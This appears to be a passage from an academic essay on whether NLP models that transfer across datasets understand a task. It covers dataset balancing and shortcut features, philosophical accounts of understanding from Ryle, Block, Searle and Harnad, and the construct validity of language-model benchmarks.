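Gardner and colleagues had already distinguished building a useful system from testing what it understands. A system that sorts film reviews benefits from knowing that "amazing" is usually positive, but this knowledge makes it harder to test whether the system understands how language expresses sentiment. The usefulness of such default assumptions is therefore a better reason not to balance the training data than not to balance the test data.

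A fully balanced dataset would have to label "very good" negative half the time, which is wrong, and nobody proposes to build one. This extreme case shows that "spurious" can't mean "any correlation between the text and the label", because the task itself consists of such correlations. It doesn't show that moderate balancing is pointless. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but they leave open whether some intermediate amount would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

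The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features suggests which correlations to remove. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features, such as the word "pizza", that are correlated with the label but could be changed without changing it. Balancing works well for these, but Joshi and colleagues find that for necessary features, such as negation, a model also needs more examples of the rare combinations. Erasing a necessary feature from the model's internal representation is worse. When they removed information about word overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that weren't entailments, while removing information about "!!" did little harm.

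Even moderate balancing is difficult in practice. When Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI, the average imbalance of single words fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but the average for two-word phrases rose from 5.9 to 12.2. This result supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's point about combinations, at least for this method.

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) propose training models only on examples that fit a dataset's shortcuts and testing them only on examples that break them. This is the opposite of balancing the dataset, which they worry leaves subtle shortcuts in place and makes them harder to notice. Across four datasets, their approach lowered scores on the shortcut-breaking examples by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on how they sorted the examples.

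Good performance on this test would be strong evidence that a model uses task features, because a model relying on a shortcut would almost certainly fail. Failure is harder to interpret, because even a model capable of learning the task may fail when the training data no longer contain the examples that could have taught it to do better.

### Is using task features enough for understanding?

Even if a researcher has good evidence that a model uses task features in the right combinations, whether the model understands the task depends on what understanding is.

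#### Understanding as reliable performance

On one view, understanding something means being able to handle it correctly in varied conditions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a version of this in 1949, treating understanding as a form of know-how. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar standard to language models. By its definition, a model comprehends a question if its answer changes whenever the core meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

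To measure how much a model depends on a question's core meaning, researchers took questions it had answered correctly and altered them in two ways. In "What is 50 times 20?", they hid either the 50, which changes the core meaning, or the word "is", which doesn't. The score is the share of answers that change in the first case minus the share in the second. If hiding a number changes 95% of the answers and hiding a minor word changes 20%, the score is 0.75. Most of the models they tested depended on core meaning to some degree, and the more accurate models generally depended on it more. The researchers also point out that a change of wording can throw off a model that still comprehends the question, so a drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove a lack of understanding.

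On this view, successful transfer counts directly towards understanding, but it is only one of many conditions. A model that does well on one new dataset may fail on another. OPT 30B, for example, did well on MultiNLI but failed on PAWS.

#### Understanding as mechanism or grounding

Other philosophers hold that performance is never enough to show understanding, because what happens inside the system matters too. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, without being intelligent. The same objection applies to the measure Han and colleagues used, because a table of answers to every two-digit multiplication, with a rule for finding the numbers in a question, could get a perfect score.

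John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) has a similar structure, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the classic argument on this question. A person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces good answers without understanding them. Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that symbols get their meaning from a connection to something outside language, such as perception. Without that connection, a system is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by observing that people can't learn a language just by listening to the radio.

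If meaning requires this kind of grounding, no transfer score between two text datasets can establish understanding, because a system without grounding could in principle get the same score. But the objection is clearest for models trained only on text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of the most powerful models now also process images, audio or video, which may or may not connect them to the world in the right way.

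Requiring a certain mechanism doesn't automatically rule out language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding by how a model organises information internally:

- Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that links the different ways in which one thing can appear.
- Understanding the state of the world requires the model to connect such features into facts and keep track of changes.
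- Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that connects the facts, so that the model no longer has to rely on having memorised them.

They argue that studies of models' internal workings have found organisation of all three kinds. Transfer gives only indirect evidence of how a model is organised. A compact mechanism should work on examples the model hasn't memorised, so success on new data makes one more likely. But a collection of memorised rules that covers both datasets would produce the same score, and only looking inside the model could distinguish the two.

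#### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they use test scores to measure reasoning or personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of another benchmark for something similar. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition.

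Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares theories of validity that roughly match the two views of understanding. On Denny Borsboom's causal theory, a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. The older theory, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, defines an ability by its relations to other abilities and to test results. Freiesleben prefers the older theory for language models because it doesn't require proof that something called "reasoning" exists inside them.

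On that theory, two independently built benchmarks for the same task should rank models similarly. A correlation between benchmarks is related to cross-dataset transfer, but it compares many models, while a transfer score measures how well one model's training carries over. Both can mislead in the same way, because a shortcut that the two datasets share would raise both the correlation and the transfer score.

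Model size can also produce a correlation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers apply psychologists' standard statistical models to benchmark scores, the "abilities" they extract often reflect little more than model size. Freiesleben also asks for evidence that scores don't correlate with abilities that should be unrelated, to make sure that a benchmark doesn't measure something unintended. In a transfer study, that could mean checking that models that score high on full NLI pairs don't also score high when they see only the hypothesis.

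#### A claim that both views allow

People who disagree about what understanding is can at least agree that the model has learned a pattern that predicts the labels in both datasets, and that none of the simpler explanations tested so far accounts for its score. Those who equate understanding with reliable performance can treat this as one of the conditions a model must meet, while those who require a certain mechanism or grounding can treat it as behaviour that any account of the model's internal workings must explain.

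A paper should name the datasets and the explanations it tested, which it can do without saying that the model "understands" the task. For example, it could report that a model trained on SNLI labels JOCI's pairs more accurately than the majority baseline, the untuned model and a hypothesis-only model. It could also report that the model's answers stay correct when the researchers remove negative words without changing the label.
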